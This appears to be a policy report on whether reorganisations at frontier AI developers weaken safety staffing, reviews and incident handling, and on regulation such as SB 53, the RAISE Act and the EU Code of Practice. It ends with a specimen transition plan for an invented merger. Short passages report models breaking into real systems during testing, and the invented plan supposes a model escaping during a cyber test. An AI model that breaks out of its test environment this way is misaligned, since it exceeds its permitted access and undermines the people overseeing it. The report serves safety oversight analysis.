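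Neither SignalFire nor Zeki separates safety staff from other staff. The closest available comparison uses Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate in Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's long-term safety researchers had fallen from about 30 to 16. If people leave at a steady rate, 67% retention over two years means that about 18% leave each year, so a group of 30 would lose five or six people in one year, or ten in two. A loss of 14 is far above that rate if it took one year, but only moderately above it if it took two. The estimate therefore suggests that these researchers left faster than other staff, but it doesn't establish how much faster.

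The size of OpenAI's safety staff depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. In May 2024 Fortune wrote that "many dozens" of OpenAI employees still worked on AI safety, three months before Kokotajlo counted 16. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, put the figure at about 200 during the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. He included the teams that write the rules for model behaviour and investigate misuse. Much of the twelvefold difference between his figure and Kokotajlo's comes from how safety staff were defined rather than from growth.

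Kolter's figure also shows that few departures become public. At 18% a year, a group of 200 would lose about 22 people in 227 days. News reports named about four people, mostly senior, who left safety or ethics posts at OpenAI in that period. Nobody outside the company knows when the others left.

OpenAI's growth alone could have more than doubled its yearly number of departures. The company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to more than 1,700 by September 2024, according to The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024).

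Departures between restructurings are the hardest to measure, partly because OpenAI has had so few periods without one. Some safety staff do leave at such times. OpenAI dismissed three researchers about two months after its last reported reorganisation, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic almost four months before it filed to list. These cases show that prominent exits can happen without a restructuring, but calculating a normal rate would require the dates of all departures, including those that never made the news.

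### Whether departures cluster

Senior departures at OpenAI seem to cluster around its 2026 reorganisations. Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news portal, counted at least 11 senior exits between April and 13 July. These were in fields including video generation, chips, data centres and safety, so the pattern could reflect a wider change of leadership.

Money may have affected when staff left. OpenAI bought back almost $7 billion of shares from employees, and some received more than $10 million each. Two people told the Financial Times that staff were exhausted and that some saw the buyback as a chance to leave, according to Wallstreetcn. One large investor saw the upheaval as ordinary tidying up before a stock market listing.

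Competition for researchers also affects companies that are not reorganising their safety teams. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that the start-up Thinking Machines had lost four co-founders within a year. One was Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former head of safety systems, who was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself.

Restructurings can also result from safety staff leaving. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after the team's leaders resigned, and closed its AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage left. In both cases the departures probably helped cause the restructuring, so the two were almost certain to occur together. An earlier dispute over safety can also cause both departures and restructuring, and such a dispute may have contributed to OpenAI's board crisis in 2023.

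Kokotajlo described a slower process. He told Fortune that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI shifted towards products. If he is right, closing a team may have been one more sign of a change that researchers had already noticed.

The public evidence does not show that safety staff on teams testing frontier models leave at a higher rate during restructurings than they do at other times, or than their colleagues do. Restructuring still plausibly adds to safety departures, and the cuts at Twitter and Meta show that it can.

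### Whether reviews weaken

There is better evidence that reviews have become more hurried, but the timing doesn't match restructurings well. Before OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, it squeezed its GPT-4o tests into one week. An unnamed company representative later admitted that this was "just not the best way to do it", according to The Verge.

An even earlier lapse came before the board crisis of November 2023 and all of the team closures. According to NeuronFeed, Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model.

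Commercial pressure could produce such lapses without a restructuring. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of gradual drift away from safety standards in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. Restructuring could speed up this drift by removing people who remember the old standard, but a single shortened safety review is not enough to tell which cause was responsible.

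Faster releases also make hours of testing hard to compare. A developer that used to release two models a year and now releases eight may spend less time testing each one, even with a larger safety team. Some of that reduction may be harmless if each model differs little from the last.

The Astra case counts against the claim that restructuring quickly disables a review. OpenAI applied its highest cyber threshold within about ten days of dividing up the Preparedness team's work. According to Wallstreetcn, Dylan Scandinaro, the team's former head, stayed at the company and moved to studying the safety of AI that can improve itself. OpenAI could therefore still draw on his knowledge.

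Meta is the clearest case for the claim that safety lapses cluster around restructurings, because it cut human reviewers while automating their work. It is unclear, though, whether the automated reviews catch fewer problems. Elsewhere, pressure to release models explains the weakened reviews better than restructuring does.

### Whether incidents follow

The claim that safety lapses cluster around restructurings has the least support. OpenAI missed a warning in late May 2026, weeks before the reported July reorganisation, and xAI's image scandal came before the SpaceX purchase. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Similar incidents at three developers suggest a shared cause, such as more capable models running in poorly isolated test environments.

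That comparison does not rule out a role for restructuring, because all three companies had restructured or were preparing to do so within about a year of the incidents. A developer that had kept the same structure would be a more informative comparison, but no frontier developer with a similar record of testing has done so.

Incident databases can also make safety lapses appear to cluster around restructurings by counting a restructuring itself as an incident. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, lists the reported end of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes, as an incident or hazard in itself. Counting such entries near restructurings would show a link even if no model had caused harm.

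A search after a reorganisation may also uncover older incidents. Anthropic found its fourth case only when it gathered material for an outside reviewer. Sorting incidents by disclosure date would put it in August, seven months after it happened.

So far there is no good evidence that AI restructurings cause incidents. They may still be unsafe, since any harm could take years to appear, as it did at Texas City.

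### A study that could settle the question

A useful study would start with every restructuring at several developers, including those followed by no known problem. Researchers would define "restructuring", the outcomes and the period to examine before seeing the data, so that they could not choose a period to fit the departures.

Companies probably already have much of the necessary information in payroll systems, test logs and internal messages, but the study would need it in a consistent form.

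| Data | Details needed | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing counts | Monthly numbers for safety and other research staff, with resignation dates and reasons | Separates safety losses from general turnover |
| Testing per release | Planned and actual hours, human and automated, and any tests dropped | Shows whether a review became shorter or just more efficient |
| Safety objections | Date, person responsible, written answer and any decision to overrule | Shows whether objections lost influence or came before the restructuring |
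| Incidents and near misses | Dates of occurrence and discovery, and the amount of activity searched | Prevents a wider search from looking like a rise in incidents |
| Restructuring plans | Dates of the first proposal, decision, announcement and completion | Shows which events came before planning began |

Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers document safety objections and answer them in writing. Researchers could use these records to test whether disputes lead to restructurings. If objections rose sharply before anyone proposed a reorganisation, the dispute may have helped cause it. If objections were steady until the announcement and managers then began overruling more of them, that would suggest the restructuring contributed to the overruling.

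For departures, the best comparison is between safety staff and other researchers at the same company, using difference-in-differences. Suppose 1.5% of each group leaves in an ordinary month, and that during transition periods the rate rises to 4% among safety staff and 2.5% among other researchers. The increase is 2.5 percentage points for safety staff and 1 point for the others, and the difference of 1.5 points amounts to three additional departures a month in a safety staff of 200. The effect of a share buyback or a rival's hiring campaign would largely cancel out if it affected both groups equally, but a campaign aimed especially at safety researchers would still distort the result.

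Researchers could then move the restructuring dates at random thousands of times and repeat the calculation each time. If random dates often produced an excess as large as the real ones, the apparent cluster would be weak evidence of a link between restructurings and safety lapses. This test would address the problem of OpenAI's frequent reorganisations.

One reorganisation would still provide too little data. With annual turnover of 18%, a safety staff of 200 loses about three people a month. Seven or more would leave in about one ordinary month in twenty, so departures could double in a single month by chance. If departures doubled across six separate transition months, about 40 people would leave instead of 20, which would be very hard to explain by chance.

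Comparing testing hours across releases can mislead, because a minor update may need less work than a new flagship model. Researchers could instead compare each review with the plan its evaluators wrote before the launch date was set. They could then ask independent experts to judge whether any omitted tests mattered, without telling them whether the release fell during a restructuring.

Serious incidents are too rare to be the study's only measure, so it should also track near misses, overdue tests and unanswered warnings for several years after each restructuring. If those measures stayed steady, and safety staff left no faster than other researchers, the claim that restructuring weakens safety work would be much harder to defend. If the measures began rising before anyone had proposed restructuring, an earlier dispute or commercial pressure would be a more likely cause.

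## What regulators could require of an AI developer that restructures

Nobody has run such a study, and no law yet requires frontier developers to keep all the records it would need. California, New York and the European Union regulate how these companies assess and report dangers, and six companies have made voluntary pledges to the White House. Most of the duties are the same whether or not a developer is restructuring.

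### What the current rules cover

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Merger or acquisition | Conversion | Safety team closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No specific duty | No specific duty | A duty only if the closure changes or breaches the published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New ownership statement, in most cases | New statement if the main owners change | Same as California |
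| EU Code of Practice | In use | Reassessment if the deal undermines the framework | Same | Same |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | None | None |

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, the framework must describe how the company reviews a model before deploying it and which "internal governance practices" ensure it does so.

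Closing a safety team can therefore matter if the framework gives that team a job. The company must then follow the framework or change it, and it must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. But a company that promises only that "qualified staff" will test each model can close any team without changing its framework. The 30 days start when the framework changes, and the evaluators may have left by then. The penalty for breaking the framework is up to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation before its listing.

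An acquisition can also subject a small developer to the heavier duties, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. A start-up earning $50 million a year could be classed as a large developer if a company earning $10 billion bought it.

Of the four laws, only New York's explicitly requires a developer to act when ownership changes. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of the RAISE Act, requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement when ownership of the model passes to someone else or when the reported information changes materially. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50% or more. Operating without a current statement costs $1,000 a day.

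The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, so it would reveal a new owner but not a smaller safety staff. The framework duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follow California's. The penalty is higher for repeat violations, at up to $3 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

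The EU comes closest to regulating a reorganisation itself. Its AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to define who is responsible for severe risks at each level of the company and to give those people adequate resources. They must also reassess their safety framework if they have reason to believe that something has undermined it or will. The Code does not list mergers or team closures as examples, but a plan to disband the team that runs safety tests would plausibly require a reassessment, even before the plan was carried out.

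Signatories to the Code send an updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show compliance in other ways.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no penalties, though President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating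 ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A signatory could form its team in December and break it up in March without penalty.

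### Federal override and California's next steps

A federal law could displace any state rule on restructuring. SB 53 expressly yields to a federal law that overrides it, and also yields where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

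SB 53 was still in effect in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes it as a first step that has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Accord creates no federal requirements that could replace these laws, but it allows for later legislation.

California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and the announcement does not mention mergers or reorganisations.

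### Seven protections

Regulators' most important choice is which events trigger the requirements. A rule limited to mergers would not have covered OpenAI's disbanding of its Superalignment team or Meta's automation of its risk reviews. A rule that applied only when a new person gained control would not have covered xAI's purchase of X or SpaceX's purchase of xAI, because Musk controlled both companies in each deal.

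A better rule would apply when a developer changes its ownership or legal form, or when it significantly changes its safety function. Significant changes would be ones such as closing or moving a safety team, changing whom its head reports to, or cutting a tenth of safety posts within 12 months. Adding up the cuts over a year guards against developers avoiding the rule by splitting a large cut into smaller ones. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

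| Protection | Trigger | What the developer does | Who verifies it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Either trigger | Tells the regulator 20 working days ahead, in confidence | Regulator | Daily fine; order to suspend the change |
| Staffing baseline | Applies at all times | Records safety roles, skills and hours, and justifies them | Outside auditor, every year | Daily fine until corrected |
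| Safety transition plan | Either trigger | Names an owner for every safety task during and after the change | Regulator, with advice from the auditor | The change cannot start |
| Release hold | Notice of the change | Holds major releases until it meets the handover criteria | Outside auditor | Court order; fine linked to the model's revenue |
| Outside audit | Before the change, then after six and 12 months | Opens its records, systems and staff to the auditor | Regulator, which approves the auditor | Second audit at the developer's expense |
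| Protection for staff | Applies at all times | Does not retaliate or use exit terms that block safety reports | Courts and the attorney general | Damages; the exit terms are void |
| Binding the successor | Closing of the deal or conversion | Keeps existing safety commitments until it justifies new ones | Regulator | Same fines as for the original developer |

Regulators could require AI developers to give advance notice of changes to their safety teams, which no frontier developer has to do now. British nuclear operators already give ONR at least 20 working days' notice of significant changes, and OpenAI owes California 21 days' notice of certain changes of control. The notice should be confidential, since news of a merger can move share prices. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI might have needed to move safety staff overnight,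 and a regulator could accept notice two days later.

Nuclear operators already keep staffing baselines, and merging railroads file current and proposed staff numbers, but nobody has tried a baseline at an AI developer. Defining safety staff would be hard. Estimates for OpenAI have ranged from 16 people to about 200, depending on who counts. Recording roles, such as running biology tests or answering alerts at night, would avoid much of that dispute. The developer should also have to explain why its numbers are sufficient. Otherwise a company with three safety trainers could comply by reporting that number accurately, even if three were too few.

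Large US railroads already file safety transition plans when they merge. A similar plan for an AI developer should name a person for each task, because a department can still formally exist after everyone who knew the work has left. The plan should also name a deputy and state how many hours the task needs.

The release hold is the least tested idea. Nuclear operators use hold points during a reorganisation, but they normally keep selling electricity. The hold would have to cover wide internal use as well as public release, since the Hugging Face break-in began with internal tests. Security fixes and small updates should be exempt. The hold should begin when notice is given, or a developer could rush out a model before the reorganisation started.

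A developer can also delay the restructuring instead of the model. In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would delay its share listing until it "could make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. The delay was voluntary, and OpenAI would decide when it had met the condition.

Outside evaluators have begun auditing AI developers, though not as a condition of restructuring. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can be given access to a company and still be unable to publish its best evidence. Auditors of a restructuring should therefore send their full findings to the regulator, even if the public version is redacted. They should also audit the developer before it restructures, so that later audits can be compared with the first.

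California is slowly building a supply of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that in September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set a May 2027 deadline for the verification organisations' application rules. It also asked officials to study whether large developers should have to host these organisations inside their laboratories.

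### Staff who object and companies that inherit promises

SB 53 already bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Developers also cannot use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

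The law also makes it easier to challenge a dismissal during a reorganisation. An evaluator who loses their post after objecting to a shortened test must first show that the objection was probably one factor in the decision. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have removed the evaluator anyway. A genuine reorganisation plan written before the objection would help the company, which gives it a reason to document its plans early.

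This protection has gaps. It covers only employees with a safety role, so a researcher who trains models and notices a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection also does not mention reports to outside evaluators, and Tomek Korbak handled contact of this kind at OpenAI before his dismissal. Exit agreements can still forbid former employees from criticising the company in public. A stronger rule would add approved auditors to the list of people staff may tell and ban developers from making earned equity depend on silence about safety.

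The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has enforced a similar rule. In 2023 it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over agreements that could discourage staff from reporting to the agency, including releases that departing employees signed to receive deferred pay. The rule covers possible breaches of securities law, so it would help a safety researcher only if the company had also misled investors.

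Safety promises can be lost in a sale. In a full merger, the surviving company generally takes on the other's contracts and debts, but a company that buys only assets, such as a model and the computers that run it, usually does not. A safety framework is a published policy, so it may not bind anyone after the sale. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but a buyer could replace a strict framework with a weaker one and publish a justification afterwards.

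Privacy regulation offers a partial precedent. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned both companies that WhatsApp still had to honour its privacy promises to users. Regulators could require an AI developer's new owner to keep each model under its existing safety framework for 12 months after a deal, unless an outside auditor agreed that the replacement was at least as protective.

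### A specimen plan for an invented merger

The developers Alder and Brook are invented, as are the people and figures below. Alder is buying Brook. Their new models, Alder-5 and Brook-3, are each due for a four-week release review in July 2027.

| Subject | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Timetable | Notice on 1 March 2027; closing on 1 June; transition ends on 1 December at the earliest |
| Responsibility | Alder's chief executive signs the plan, and the board's safety committee reviews it every month |
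| Staffing baseline | 64 safety posts at Alder and 26 at Brook. All 90 remain until the six-month audit; Alder then proposes 84 |
| Evaluators' time | The July reviews need 3,900 hours, but 38 evaluators will have 3,648. The Brook-3 review moves to September |
| Release hold | No major release or wide internal use until all handovers are complete, the merged team has passed a practice review and at least 28 trained evaluators are in post |
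| Frameworks | Each model keeps its present framework for 12 months |
| Objections | A named manager answers each one in writing within ten working days and copies the auditor |
| Reversal | Brook's test systems keep running until Alder's give matching results |
| Audit | An outside auditor reports before closing and again after six and 12 months |

| Task | Owner now | Owner from 1 June (deputy) | Handover is complete when |
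|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry tests | Osei at Alder, Lind at Brook | Osei (Lind) | They rate the same model separately and explain any difference |
| Cyber tests | Marsh at Alder, Ruiz at Brook | Ruiz (Marsh) | Ruiz has run a full test on Alder's systems |
| Manipulation tests | Nobody at Alder, Haddad at Brook | Haddad (new hire) | Haddad has tested Alder's current model |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Chen at Alder, a contractor at Brook | Chen (Ruiz) | Alerts from both companies reach one rota |
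| Stopping a run at night | Duty manager at Alder, founder at Brook | Duty manager on the rota (Chen) | A night exercise stops a run within 30 minutes |

Brook-3 is delayed because the transition could leave too few testing hours for both reviews. Each evaluator normally has 30 hours a week for testing, so 38 evaluators have 4,560 hours in four weeks, which is enough for both. If the transition takes a fifth of their time, they have 3,648 hours, 252 fewer than the reviews need. Alder-5 alone needs 2,400 hours, which 25 evaluators could just cover at the reduced rate. The minimum of 28 evaluators leaves 288 hours to investigate a surprising result.

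Writing down the owners also shows that nobody at Alder tests for manipulation, a gap that existed before the merger. Under the plan, Ruiz leads the cyber tests and is also the deputy for monitoring. If a model escaped during a cyber test while Chen was on leave, Ruiz would have to investigate the test and run the response at the same time. A scenario exercise would probably reveal this problem. The regulator should ask for a different deputy before accepting the plan.

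### Deals that hire the staff and license the technology

A developer can take over much of a rival without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three co-founders of Inflection, the developer of the Pi chatbot, and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company under a new chief executive. That year, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI.

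When one company hires another's staff and licenses its technology, safety work can weaken at both. The company that loses staff may still have users and a model to monitor but few people who know how the model works. The hiring company gets people and technology but may not take on the framework that governed them. New York's ownership trigger would probably not apply, because a licence doesn't transfer ownership of the model. A staff move alone would not trigger any specific duty under SB 53 either.

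Competition regulators have shown that a broader definition can work. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger under UK law because Microsoft had acquired the team, its know-how and access to the technology. It then cleared the deal on competition grounds. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger in substance, but ended its inquiry after EU member states withdrew the requests that would have let it investigate.

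A safety rule could apply when one developer hires at least a quarter of another's research or safety staff within 12 months and the two companies agree a licence, payment or waiver of legal claims. Requiring such an agreement would exclude ordinary recruitment. If 20 of a laboratory's 70 researchers moved to a rival under a licensing deal, both companies would have to file plans. If the same 20 left one by one for better pay, only the laboratory would have to update its staffing baseline.

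No plan could make the researchers stay. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a rule that trapped safety staff in their jobs would discourage people from taking those jobs, so the regulator would have to put the duty on the companies. The hiring company could, for example, agree to lend back an evaluator for three months, until the old model had a trained monitor.

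Partial purchases create a similar problem. A requirement triggered only by majority ownership would not have covered Meta's deal with Scale AI. Scale was not a frontier developer, but a buyer could use the same arrangement with one.

### Cost, delay and competition

Writing the plan could take up the staff time it is meant to protect. If 15 of Alder's safety staff spent four 40-hour weeks on it, they would use 2,400 hours, as many as the whole Alder-5 review. Integration managers should therefore write most of the plan, with evaluators checking the parts about their own work. The plan should also be much shorter than the one Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern filed.

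Frequent reorganisation would increase the burden. At OpenAI's reported pace in 2026, five separate 20-working-day notices would have covered about 100 of the roughly 160 working days between January and mid-August. A developer could reduce the burden by filing one notice for a planned series of changes. The rule would slow down a developer that could not predict its next reorganisation a month ahead, as it is partly intended to do.

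Managers may object to a regulator drawing their organisation chart, so the rules could leave that choice to them. OpenAI could still place its safety teams under the head of research, but it would have to show who an evaluator can appeal to when that head rejects an objection. FRA similarly distinguishes how railroads combine from whether they may combine. Rejecting a plan would still interfere with management, so the regulator should have a deadline and give written reasons.

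A developer can also file a good plan and not follow it. Compliance on paper hid weaknesses at British Energy and after the Conrail takeover. Auditors should therefore watch a practice review, interview junior staff without their managers, and check whether the tests listed in the plan have been run. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about following a framework could support these checks if the developer made the plan part of its framework.

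Few officials have the expertise to judge a frontier model. They need less expertise to check whether someone is responsible for the cyber tests, but they do need technical knowledge to decide whether 28 evaluators are enough. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. People with the right skills also move between government and industry. Since working on that report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's emergency services office. New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. That money could pay for specialists, but the state would still have to compete with the companies' salaries.

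The strongest objection to a hold is that it gives rivals an advantage. In the invented merger, Brook-3 is two months late, and a competitor that is not restructuring can release at once. Companies often reorganise because they are already behind, as Meta did in 2025, so a hold may hurt a weak competitor most. However, the developer chooses when to restructure. The hold ends when the developer meets the criteria, so it can shorten the hold by preparing the handovers before the deal closes.

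Different rules in different states would add to the cost. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws partly because they could fragment regulation, Xinhua reported. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. A national rule would reduce duplication and cover every US developer equally. It would reach foreign developers only if it also applied to models offered in the United States, just as New York's law applies to models operating in that state.

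### What existing agencies could do

New York's new office seems best placed to act without a new law. Developers' disclosure statements must already contain "all the information required by the office", and developers must renew them when that information changes materially. If the office asked each developer to list its safety roles and who fills them, closing a team could become a reportable change. Developers might argue in court that the legislature meant only the owners, addresses and contacts it listed. Even if the office won, it would learn about most changes after they happened, and the disclosure section doesn't let it hold back a release.

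California's attorney general can enforce a developer's published framework and could negotiate further terms with OpenAI under their existing agreement. Requiring every developer to give notice or file a transition plan would need new legislation. These duties would fit well in the November 2026 recommendations, which already propose continuing outside verification.

US competition agencies receive advance notice of large mergers and normally have 30 days to review them before they close. They look for harm to competition, so they could not block a deal simply because it left no one responsible for a safety test. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a buyer that advertises safety commitments it has dropped. The SEC can require listed developers to correct misleading statements to investors, but it has no general power to set staffing levels for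 model tests.

In Europe, the AI Office can already request documents from developers of the most capable models. It could ask a restructuring developer to show who now holds each responsibility in its framework. The Code's general duty to reassess a weakened framework gives the office a reason to ask before a merger closes, though it would first have to learn of the merger.

The quickest route in the United States may be the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Their minimum internal standards could include a staffing baseline and a rule that every safety task keeps its current owner until a successor is ready. The outside auditors could check both in their first reviews. This would not require legislation, but a company that broke the rule would not be fined, and the public would find out only if the company or its auditor disclosed it.
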